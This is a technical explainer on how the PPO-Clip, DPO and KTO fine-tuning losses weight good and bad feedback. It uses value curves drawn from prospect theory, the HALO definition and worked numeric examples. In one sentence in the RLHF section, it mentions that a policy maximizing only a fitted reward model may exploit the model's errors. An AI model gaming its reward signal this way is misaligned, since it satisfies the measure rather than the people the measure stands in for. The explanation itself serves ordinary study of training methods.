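# How PPO-Clip, DPO and KTO implicitly weight good and bad feedback when fine-tuning language models

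## What does it mean for a training loss to weight feedback?

In fine-tuning on feedback, developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text, using judgements of its answers. These judgements come from people, other models, and programs that check a sum or run a piece of code. A training loss is the formula that converts a judgement into a number that training tries to reduce, and it also determines how strongly each judgement changes the model. Three such losses are widely used. PPO-Clip is the clipped version of Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad.

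PPO-Clip, DPO and KTO are all meant to make good answers more probable relative to bad ones. They differ in how strongly each answer changes the model, which depends on whether the answer was good or bad and on how much training has already changed the model.

Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with a good answer, Canberra, and a bad one, Sydney. Suppose the model initially gives Canberra with probability 0.4 and Sydney with probability 0.5. Let $d$ be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of Canberra over Sydney. Loss A is $-d$. Loss B is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Both losses use the same two labels, and both fall as Canberra gains on Sydney. The last two columns show how much each loss falls per unit increase in $d$, which measures how strongly it pushes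 the model toward Canberra over Sydney.

| Probability of Canberra, Sydney | Odds multiplied by | Push under loss A | Push under loss B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5 (start) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.1 (training has worked) | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.2, 0.75 (training has gone wrong) | 1/3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Loss A pushes as hard on a pair the model has already learned as on one it gets badly wrong, and because it has no minimum, it would keep driving the probability of Sydney towards zero indefinitely. Loss B, which is the DPO loss with its scaling constant set to 1, pushes only weakly on the learned pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, reports that removing the variable weight can make the language model degenerate, even with the same labels.

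### Policy, reference model and the RLHF objective

Researchers call the model under training the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. For a prompt $x$ it gives every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (the word fragments in which the model writes). Beside the policy, trainers keep a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a copy that the updates leave alone. The policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's is the probability ratio, and the logarithm of that ratio is the implied reward:

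$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the reference model is the initial policy, the implied rewards in the second row of the table are $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats for Canberra and $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ nats for Sydney. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Some methods multiply the implied reward by a constant.

The reference model usually comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. The feedback stage adds bad answers, which SFT does not include. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this among the main differences between the two stages: a model in SFT learns one particular response, whereas feedback also marks responses to avoid.

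*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training procedure that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models and that much later work builds on. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. This model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the team trained the policy with PPO on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its responses. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

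Getting from rankings to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward $r$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A gap of 0 means that each response is equally likely to win, a gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means that it wins 88% of the time. Only gaps matter, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the rewards so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. The model also allows for noise, which is necessary because two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons in Ouyang and colleagues' data.

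With a reward model $r_\phi$ in hand, the obvious plan is to make the policy's average reward as high as possible. The trouble is that $r_\phi$ is a fitted approximation, and, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a policy that maximizes it alone may exploit its errors. The standard RLHF objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

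The KL divergence in the second term is the average implied reward over responses that the policy produces. For the Canberra policy in the second row, it is $0.8\times0.69+0.1\times(-1.61)=0.39$ nats, if the remaining tenth of the probability has stayed where it was. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is small, 0.039 points of reward, and at $\beta=5$ it is almost two points.

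*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of this penalty to language models, and it gives several reasons for using it. The penalty preserves some randomness in the output and keeps the policy from moving to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. In the style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because raters judged only the style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

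Training recipes have grown since InstructGPT. Lambert gives the example of Tülu 3, an openly documented model trained on about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Leading models in 2026 go through many more rounds, but most still use a reward and a reference model, as in the objective above.

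### Two senses of "large" feedback

Feedback arrives as pairs (this answer is better than that one), as good/bad labels on single answers, or as scores. InstructGPT's contractors supplied all three by ranking outputs, ticking yes-or-no boxes for faults such as made-up facts and harmful advice, and rating overall quality from 1 to 7. Pairs became the default because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores in early trials by Ziegler and colleagues, who found comparisons almost as useful for training. Good/bad labels are plentiful, so Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss that needs only these labels.

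Feedback can be converted from one form to another, but the conversion loses or distorts information. A trainer can turn a pair into two labels by marking the winner good and the loser bad, though the loser may have been a decent answer. A trainer can also turn scores into pairs by keeping their order and discarding the size of the gap between them, which Lambert describes as the most common practice. Meta kept some of that gap information in Llama 2 by adding a margin to the reward model's loss, but removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

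Suppose a judge scores two answers to one prompt 7 and 1, and two answers to another prompt 5 and 4. PPO uses the advantage, which is the amount by which an output's external reward (here, the judge's score) exceeds a baseline. If the baseline is the average of each pair, the advantages are +3 and −3 for the first prompt and +0.5 and −0.5 for the second, so the first prompt's answers initially get six times the weight. Standard DPO gets two pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and standard KTO gets two good answers and two bad ones. Neither loss depends on how far apart the scores were. A trainer can modify either method to use this information, for instance by giving extreme scores a larger coefficient, as Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for KTO.

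The other sense of "large" concerns the implied reward, which is a property of the model and needs no judge. It enters all three losses. DPO uses the gap between the implied rewards of the two answers in a pair, and KTO compares one answer's implied reward with a reference point. PPO-Clip has no logarithm in its formula, but it does have a probability ratio for each token, and *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) points out that this ratio is the exponential of the token's implied reward. In PPO, the ratio compares the policy with a recent snapshot of itself, so the token's implied reward resets to zero each time trainers refresh the snapshot. The KL penalty in RLHF uses a different copy of the model, typically the SFT model, which stays fixed. DPO and KTO, as originally described, use a single fixed copy throughout.

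The two kinds of reward are easy to mix up. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a simplified PPO in which every good answer counted +1 and every bad one −1, and they added a note to say that these numbers were not the implied rewards. Theory does tie the two together at one point. As Rafailov and colleagues show, the policy that solves the RLHF objective exactly satisfies

$$r_\phi(x,y)=\beta\,r_\theta(x,y)+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

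so at that optimum one can read the external reward off the policy's probabilities, apart from a shift that Bradley-Terry ignores anyway. This is where the "reward" in "implied reward" comes from. If the reward model puts Canberra 1 point above Sydney and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy has an implied-reward gap of 2 nats, and the odds of Canberra over Sydney go up by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4.

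Before training reaches the optimum, the implied reward may not match the external reward. Training on other prompts can make a good answer less likely than it was under the reference model, so its implied reward is negative even though its external reward is high. PPO-Clip, DPO and KTO weight such an example differently.

### Slope and height

A value curve $v$ is a way to draw what a loss does with the implied reward. Let $z$ be the implied reward of a good answer, measured from the reference point, and let the loss be $L=-v(z)$. The chain rule gives the gradient:

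$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=-\,v'(z)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}$$

The height $v(z)$ has dropped out. For the logistic curve $v=\sigma$, two points are enough to show the consequence:

$$v(0)=0.50,\quad v'(0)=0.25$$
$$v(4)=0.98,\quad v'(4)=0.018$$

An answer at $z=4$ has almost twice the value of an answer at $z=0$ but only about a fourteenth of the influence on the next update. Adding 100 to the whole curve would raise both values but leave the slopes, and therefore each answer's influence, unchanged. The published KTO loss contains a constant like this, which Ethayarajh and colleagues say is there only to keep the loss from going negative and can be removed.

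An example's update weight is the slope times any coefficient in front of the curve. For a bad answer, the coefficient has the opposite sign, so the update lowers the answer's probability. Doubling the whole curve doubles every weight, which under plain gradient descent has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The relative weights across examples therefore distinguish one loss from another.

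Two examples with equal update weights can still move the model by different amounts, because the update weight is multiplied by a second factor, $\partial z/\partial\theta$, which varies from answer to answer. Trainers hold the reference model fixed, and in KTO the reference point as well, so this factor is the gradient of the policy's own log-probability. When a model picks one answer from a list, the derivative of that answer's log-probability with respect to its raw score is one minus its probability, so it is 0.6 for Canberra at probability 0.4 and 0.2 at probability 0.8.

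### The value function of prospect theory

The idea of a curve over gains and losses comes from psychology. Prospect theory is an account of how people choose between uncertain outcomes, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it and fitted a formula for the value that a person attaches to gaining or losing an amount of money $x$:

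$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\[2pt] -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

Gaining 100 dollars has a value of $100^{0.88}=57.5$, and losing 100 dollars a value of $-2.25\times57.5=-129.5$.

The two constants are medians over 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who were paid a flat 25 dollars to spend three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. In a simpler test from the same study, the median student accepted an even chance of losing 100 dollars only if the possible win was at least 202 dollars, which suggests a loss-aversion factor nearer to 2. The fitted curve predicts about 251 dollars if the probabilities are not reweighted. Tversky and Kahneman trusted the shape of the curve more than its parameters.

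That shape has three features, and each can occur without the others.

The reference point is the amount from which a person measures gains and losses. For someone who expected nothing, receiving 100 dollars is a gain of 100, with a value of 57.5. For someone who expected 150 dollars, receiving the same 100 is a loss of 50, with a value of −70.4.

Diminishing sensitivity means that each further dollar matters less the farther the outcome already lies from the reference point, in either direction. The first 100 dollars of gain add 57.5 and the second 100 add only 48.4. The exponent 0.88 produces this effect, and an exponent of 1 would remove it. The same bend makes the curve risk-averse for gains: a sure 50 dollars has a value of 31.3, while an even chance of 100 has 28.8. For losses it works the other way round, and the gamble looks better than the sure loss. (The complete theory also has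 people distort the probabilities, which adds to or offsets these effects.)

The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. If it were 1, the curve would still bend on both sides of the reference point, but a gain and a loss of the same size would count equally. With the factor kept at 2.25 and an exponent of 1, the curve would be two straight lines with a kink at the reference point, showing loss aversion without diminishing sensitivity.

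Ethayarajh and colleagues applied Tversky and Kahneman's scheme to language models, measuring outcomes in nats instead of dollars. The outcome is an answer's implied reward, and a good answer whose implied reward is below the reference point counts as a loss. The students compared heights on the value curve, because the value of a gamble depends on the values of its outcomes, whereas a gradient update uses only the curve's slope. Loss aversion still applies, because Tversky and Kahneman define it as the curve being steeper at a loss than at a gain of the same size. In their fitted curve, the slope is 0.51 at a gain of 100 dollars and 1.14 at a loss of 100 dollars.

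Diminishing sensitivity also concerns slope, but the human curve flattens slowly. Its slope falls only from 0.67 at a gain of $10 to 0.38 at a gain of $1,000. The logistic curve loses 93% of its slope between 0 and 4 nats, and beyond 4 nats an example has almost no effect on the model. This flattening is called saturation, and a training loss can saturate on one side of the reference point, on both, or on neither.

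## How is a value curve derived from a loss?

A loss formula does not come with a value curve attached. Someone has to decide what goes on the horizontal axis and where zero lies, and two people who decide differently can draw different curves for the same loss. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an implied reward $r$, a number that rises when training makes a response more probable.
2. Choose a reference point $z_0$ and let $z=r-z_0$.
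3. Rewrite the loss for one example as $a\,v(z)$ plus a constant. The curve $v$ must never decrease, and the coefficient $a$ is −1 for a response that training should favour and +1 for one that it should discourage.
4. Differentiate $v$. The slope, with any scaling of $r$, gives the example's update weight.

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), another method for training on pairs, has a simple main term, called the calibration loss. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ it is

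$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a positive constant that the trainer sets. Take the log-probability itself as the implied reward and the rejected answer's log-probability as the reference point. Then $z$ is the gap between the two, the coefficient is −1, and the curve is $v(z)=\min(0,z-\delta)$. Its slope is 1 below $\delta$ and 0 above it. With $\delta=1$, the initial Canberra model (0.4 against 0.5 for Sydney) has $z=-0.22$ and gets the full push. Once the probabilities reach 0.8 and 0.1, $z$ is 2.08 and the pair has no further effect.

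The fourth step requires some care, because the reference point may itself depend on the policy. In SLiC and DPO the reference point is another answer's implied reward, and training changes that answer too:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=-v'(z)\left(\frac{\partial r(x,y_w)}{\partial\theta}-\frac{\partial r(x,y_l)}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

In DPO, the slope of the value curve pushes two answers in opposite directions. In KTO, the trainer computes the reference point as an average and then treats it as a fixed number, so the slope pushes only one answer. To work out the update, a reader needs to know both the curve and how the trainer handles the reference point.

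The table below gives the result of the third step for each loss. $A$ is the advantage, $\varepsilon$ is PPO-Clip's clipping constant (often 0.2), and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights that a KTO trainer sets for good and bad answers.

| Loss | Implied reward | Reference point | $a$ | Curve $v(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta$ × log-ratio of the preferred answer | the same quantity for the rejected answer | −1 | $\log\sigma(z)$ |
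| KTO, good answer | log-ratio | average log-ratio of the policy's own outputs | −1 | $\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta z)$ |
| KTO, bad answer | log-ratio | average log-ratio of the policy's own outputs | +1 | $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta z)$ |
| PPO-Clip, $A>0$ | log-ratio of one token | 0 | −1 | $A\min(e^z,1+\varepsilon)$ |
| PPO-Clip, $A<0$ | log-ratio of one token | 0 | +1 | $\lvert A\rvert\max(e^z,1-\varepsilon)$ |

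The constant $\beta$ scales the axis in the DPO row and is part of the curve in the KTO rows, but either loss can be written either way. In the first version of the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues multiplied the log-ratio by $\beta$ before applying the logistic function. In a later version, they moved $\beta$ into the curve. This left the loss and its gradients unchanged but stretched the graph along the axis by a factor of $1/\beta$, which is 10 at their usual setting of $\beta=0.1$.

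### The definition of a human-aware loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues turned this kind of rewriting into a definition. They call a loss a human-aware loss (HALO) if it has the form

$$f(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\,v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big]+C_D$$

$$\text{with}\quad r_\theta(x,y)=\ell(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

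The implied reward $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio times a positive factor $\ell(y)$, which may vary with the response. In DPO this factor is $\beta$. Dividing by response length is another option, which would put long and short answers on a common scale. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model in the denominator of the ratio, so in PPO it is the recent snapshot, not the fixed copy in the KL penalty.

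The inner average is the reference point. $Q$ is a distribution over responses to the same prompt, and it determines what a response is compared against. In DPO, $Q$ assigns all its probability to the rejected answer. In the theoretical form of KTO, $Q$ is the policy's own output distribution, so the reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

The value curve $v_{x,y}$ must be non-decreasing, and the subscript indicates that it can differ for each example. The sign $a_{x,y}$ is −1 or +1. The outer average is over the feedback data $D$. The constant $C_D$ depends only on the data and includes terms such as the removable constant in the published KTO loss.

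The factor, the sign, the curve and the constant must not depend on the policy. Otherwise the definition would exclude nothing, because one could move any loss into $C_D$ and call the result human-aware. $Q$ may depend on the policy, as it does in KTO, because it enters only through the average implied reward.

The outer average also leaves out prospect theory's distortion of probabilities, because every example in the data counts at its actual frequency. Liu and colleagues give the example of a gamble that pays 50 dollars with probability 0.6 and 100 dollars with probability 0.2. A typical person might treat these probabilities as 0.5 and 0.3, overweighting the rarer, larger prize. Under the HALO definition, such a distortion can enter only through the choice of data.

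### How the definition changed

Ethayarajh and colleagues posted the KTO paper on 2 February 2024 and revised it on 3 June, 3 September and 19 November. The paper's definition of a HALO changed substantially across the revisions, so whether a given loss is a HALO can depend on the version.

| | 2 February 2024 | 3 September 2024 | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied reward | almost any function of prompt and response | scaled log-ratio | scaled log-ratio |
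| Shape of the curve | non-decreasing, concave for gains | non-decreasing, concave for gains | non-decreasing |
| May the curve differ by example? | not in the definition | not in the definition | yes |
| Axis for PPO-Clip | log-ratio | ratio × advantage | log-ratio |

The slope of a concave curve never increases from left to right. Concavity for gains was the condition that linked the February definition to Tversky and Kahneman's curve, which flattens as gains grow. Despite the name "human-aware", none of the three versions required loss aversion, so a curve with equal slopes at gains and losses of the same size could qualify under any of them.

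In February, the definition of a HALO required the implied reward only to rank responses in line with the preferences it represents, which every real-valued function does. This allowed SLiC's calibration loss to count as a HALO. Its implied reward is $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which has no reference model, and its curve $\min(0,z-\delta)$ rises linearly and then stays flat, so it is concave. By September the reward had to be a log-ratio, so a loss without a reference model no longer fitted the definition as written.

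The reference point changed too. The February definition averaged over prompts as well as responses, so raising the rewards for one prompt's answers changed the values of answers to other prompts. Suppose the data contain four prompts and someone adds 2 to the reward of every answer to one of them. The average rises by 0.5, so answers to that prompt move 1.5 to the right on the value curve and all other answers move 0.5 to the left. Preferences within each prompt do not change. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved a general form of this result to show that preference data do not determine how much value people get from each answer. The newer definition averages only over responses to the same prompt, so the added 2 raises the reward and the average equally and cancels.

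### PPO-Clip on two axes

PPO-Clip shows why the conditions were hard to settle. For one token with probability ratio $q$ and advantage $A$, the loss is

$$L=-\min\big(qA,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearer end of it. To fit this into the HALO form, one treats the prompt plus the tokens so far as the input and the next token as the output.

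The September construction plots the value against the product $u=qA$:

$$v(u)=\min\big(u,\ A(1+\mathrm{sign}(A)\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

Suppose all advantages are +1 or −1 and $\varepsilon=0.2$. For bad tokens the value equals $u$ up to −0.8 and then stays at −0.8 as $u$ approaches 0. For good tokens it equals $u$ from 0 to 1.2 and stays at 1.2 from there on. Gains have a ceiling and losses have no floor, which looks like a cautious person's attitude to money. (Strictly, a floor exists, because a token's probability cannot exceed 1. If the reference model gave the token 0.05, the ratio can reach 20 at most.)

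On the log-ratio axis, with $z=\log q$, the same loss gives the pair of curves in the earlier table:

$$v(z)=\begin{cases}A\,\min(e^{z},\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A>0\\[2pt] |A|\,\max(e^{z},\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A<0\end{cases}$$

PPO-Clip's value curves are truncated exponentials. For a good token, the curve gets steeper as $z$ rises, then goes flat at $\log(1+\varepsilon)$. For a bad token, the curve is flat below $\log(1-\varepsilon)$ and gets steeper as $z$ rises above that point.

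An exponential is convex, so the good-token curve violates the old concavity requirement between 0 and $\log(1+\varepsilon)$. The February proof used the same exponential form, so it violated the February definition. It also violated the requirement that the curve never decrease, because its bad-token branch is multiplied by the negative factor $A$ and so falls as $z$ rises. The September axis $u$ makes the good-token curve concave, since a rising line followed by a flat one is concave, but $u$ is not the log-ratio that the September definition prescribes. The current version resolves the conflict by returning to the log-ratio and dropping the concavity requirement. The separate sign $a_{x,y}$ handles bad tokens, and the curve can now differ between examples, which allows it to include $A$, whose value varies from token to token.

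Whether PPO-Clip "is" concave therefore has no answer until someone names the axis. The update does not depend on the axis. Take a good token with $A=2$ and $q=1.1$, inside the clipping interval:

| Horizontal axis | Position | Slope of the value | Movement along the axis per nat of log-probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio × advantage | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
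| Log-ratio | 0.095 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

The last column multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability, and the chain rule makes it the same in every row. On the log-ratio axis the conversion factor is 1, so the slope equals the update weight. This is a practical reason to prefer that axis when comparing losses, since on the other two a reader has to multiply the slope by a conversion factor that the graph does not show.

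A smooth, strictly increasing change of axis preserves a value curve's flat stretches, the probability ratios at which they begin, and whether the loss pushes the ratio up or down. It does not preserve curvature or symmetry. For example, Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the usual clipping interval, 0.8 to 1.2, as symmetric and the interval that worked best in their offline version of PPO, 0.25 to 4, as asymmetric. This is correct for ratios, but in log-ratios the usual interval is slightly asymmetric, from −0.22 to +0.18, and the offline interval is exactly symmetric, from −1.39 to +1.39.

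Whether the curve shows loss aversion, meaning a steeper slope at a loss than at an equal gain, also depends on the axis near the reference point. For a good token with $A=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the slopes at +0.1 and −0.1 are both 1 on the ratio axis, measured from 1. On the log-ratio axis, the slope is 1.11 at +0.1 and 0.90 at −0.1, so the curve is steeper for the gain. At +0.3, PPO-Clip's ceiling makes the curve flat on both axes, while at −0.3 it still has a slope.

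The meanings of "gain" and "loss" also depend on the axis. On the ratio-times-advantage axis, any token with a positive advantage counts as a gain, even one that training has made less probable, which would count as a loss on the log-ratio axis. The September picture of capped gains and uncapped losses therefore compares good tokens with bad ones, while a curve over the log-ratio compares tokens that have become more probable with tokens that have become less probable. Only the second comparison matches the definition's implied reward relative to a reference point.

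DPO allows the same choice of outcome and reference point. Usually the preferred answer is the outcome and the rejected one is the reference point, which gives the concave curve $\log\sigma(z)$ with $a=-1$. If the roles are swapped, the DPO loss equals $+\log(1+e^{z})$, so $a=+1$ and the curve is convex everywhere. The concavity condition in the older definitions ruled out this second reading, but both are valid under the current definition. They describe the same loss, with the same gradient.

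PPO-Clip also needs a reference point of 0, but the definition requires the reference point to be an average implied reward under some distribution $Q$. In February, Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that this average could be taken over what follows the end of the response, where extra tokens bring no advantage and the policy and the reference model should therefore agree. A more direct argument avoids this assumption about how the models behave. The average log-ratio is never negative over the policy's own outputs and never positive over the reference model's outputs, so some mixture of the two has an average of exactly 0. For the trained Canberra model (0.8 and 0.1, against 0.4 and 0.5 in the reference), the two averages are +0.39 and −0.53, and a mixture of 57% policy and 43% reference gives 0. This works at every stage of training, provided the mixture may change as the policy does.

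Liu and colleagues also interpret the clipping through prospect theory, but they derive it from the theory's account of how people distort probabilities, which the HALO definition leaves out. In their scheme, training randomly drops tokens whose ratios meet a rejection rule, so that the remaining tokens imitate the distribution a person would perceive. PPO's clipping is a special case of this scheme. A dropped token stays in the text but contributes no gradient, as is also true of a token on the flat part of a value curve. It is therefore impossible to tell from the gradients alone whether the clipping belongs to the value curve or to the perception of probability.

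### Why SLiC and conditional fine-tuning fail

The full SLiC method adds a language-modelling term to the calibration loss to keep the policy close to ordinary text. The original method computed this term on samples from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that sampling was very slow and used the SFT data instead, so in their experiments the extra term was $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for each answer $y$ in that data.

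Conditional supervised fine-tuning uses only a term of this kind. It trains the model on both good and bad answers, with a marker in the input that labels each answer as good or bad. The loss is the negative log-probability of the answer given the prompt and the marker. At inference, the operator supplies the marker for good answers.

Setting the policy equal to the reference model shows why neither is a HALO. Every log-ratio and every reference point is then 0, and the general formula reduces to the average of $a_{x,y}\,v_{x,y}(0)$ plus $C_D$. For given data, this value must be the same whichever model is used for both. DPO meets this condition because its loss at this point is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, about 0.69, for every model. The current proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues gives this loss as 0, but the error doesn't affect the argument, which only needs the loss to be constant. PPO-Clip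 also meets the condition because all its ratios are 1, so its loss is minus the average advantage, which counts here as part of the data.

The negative log-probability fails this test. It is 0.92 if both copies give Canberra a probability of 0.4, and 0.22 if both give it 0.8. The data are the same in both cases, so a curve, sign and constant that don't depend on the model can't produce both values. Conditional fine-tuning is therefore not a HALO, and neither is SLiC with its language-modelling term. SLiC's calibration loss, which qualified in February, fails the test even without that term. With $\delta=1$, it is 1.22 when both copies are the initial Canberra model and 0 when both are the trained one.

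The test swaps the reference model as well as the policy, and nobody does that during a training run. With the reference model fixed and the factor $\ell(y)$ set to 1, the negative log-probability is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-r_\theta(x,y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

and the last term never changes, so it has no effect on any update. What remains is minus the implied reward. That is a HALO under the current definition, with a straight line for its value curve and a reference point of 0, which the mixture argument supplies. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning thus produces exactly the same updates as a human-aware loss with a constant slope of 1, although it is not one itself. The same holds for conditional fine-tuning, if the reference model sees the same markers.

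A loss that meets the definition of a HALO and one that doesn't can train identical models. So if experiments show that HALOs train better models than SLiC or conditional fine-tuning, meeting the definition cannot by itself be the reason. The reason must be more specific features, such as where the value curve flattens, where its reference point is and how it treats bad answers.

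## How does DPO weight easy and hard preference pairs?

DPO trains on pairs of answers, and each pair has less effect on the policy as its margin grows. The margin is the implied reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. This weighting follows from the loss on pairs that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the RLHF objective.

Fix a prompt $x$ and a reward function $r$. For any policy $\pi$, the RLHF objective equals

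$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\text{with}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy, and the last KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Suppose Canberra has a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The reference probabilities are 0.4 for Canberra, 0.5 for Sydney and 0.1 for everything else. To get the probabilities under $\pi^*$, we multiply 0.4 by $e^{1/\beta}=e^2$ and then divide all three numbers by $Z=3.56$, which gives 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03.

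With three answers, $Z$ is easy to compute. For real text it is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can evaluate. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

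The final step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy under training and fits it by maximum likelihood. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is now the policy's margin in nats. Training needs no separate reward model or fresh samples from the policy.

### The weight of a pair

With $z=\beta m$, the value curve is $\log\sigma(z)$ and its slope is $1-\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z)$. The gradient is

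$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\partial\theta}-\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

so the update weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-z)$. (The appendix to the DPO paper has the two answers the wrong way round inside the sigmoid, but the main text is correct.) At $\beta=0.1$, the default in that paper, the numbers are:

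| Margin (nats) | $z$ | Value $\log\sigma(z)$ | Sigmoid factor $\sigma(-z)$ | Update weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −5 | −5.007 | 0.993 | 0.0993 |
| −10 | −1 | −1.313 | 0.731 | 0.0731 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.5 | 0.0500 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.313 | 0.269 | 0.0269 |
| 50 | 5 | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

Margins add up over tokens, so a 200-token answer reaches a margin of 50 nats with an average of only a quarter of a nat per token.

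The sigmoid factor $\sigma(-z)$ is a prediction error. It is the probability that the wrong answer wins under a Bradley-Terry model that uses the policy's implied rewards. At a margin of −50 nats, this probability is 99.3%, and the pair keeps nearly its full weight. At +50, it is 0.7%, and the pair has almost no effect. The factor cannot exceed 1, so moving from −50 to −100 adds almost no weight. A badly misordered pair therefore gets about twice the weight of a new pair, whose margin is 0, and about 148 times the weight of a pair at +50.

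DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, so "easy" and "hard" describe how far a pair has moved from its starting point. A pair can therefore count as learned while the model still ranks it wrongly. When training starts from the reference model, every margin is 0 and every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$, regardless of which answer is more probable and by how much. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.001 and the rejected answer 0.9. With $\beta=1$, the sigmoid factor has dropped to 0.007 once the margin reaches 5 nats, although the rejected answer is still about six times as probable as the preferred one.

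DPO gives both answers in a pair the same weight. A margin of 10 nats can mean that the preferred answer has gained 10 nats and the rejected one has not changed, that the rejected answer has lost 10 and the preferred one has not changed, or that the preferred answer has lost 20 and the rejected one 30. The factor is 0.269 in all three cases, so the weight does not correct a fall in the preferred answer's probability as long as the rejected answer falls further.

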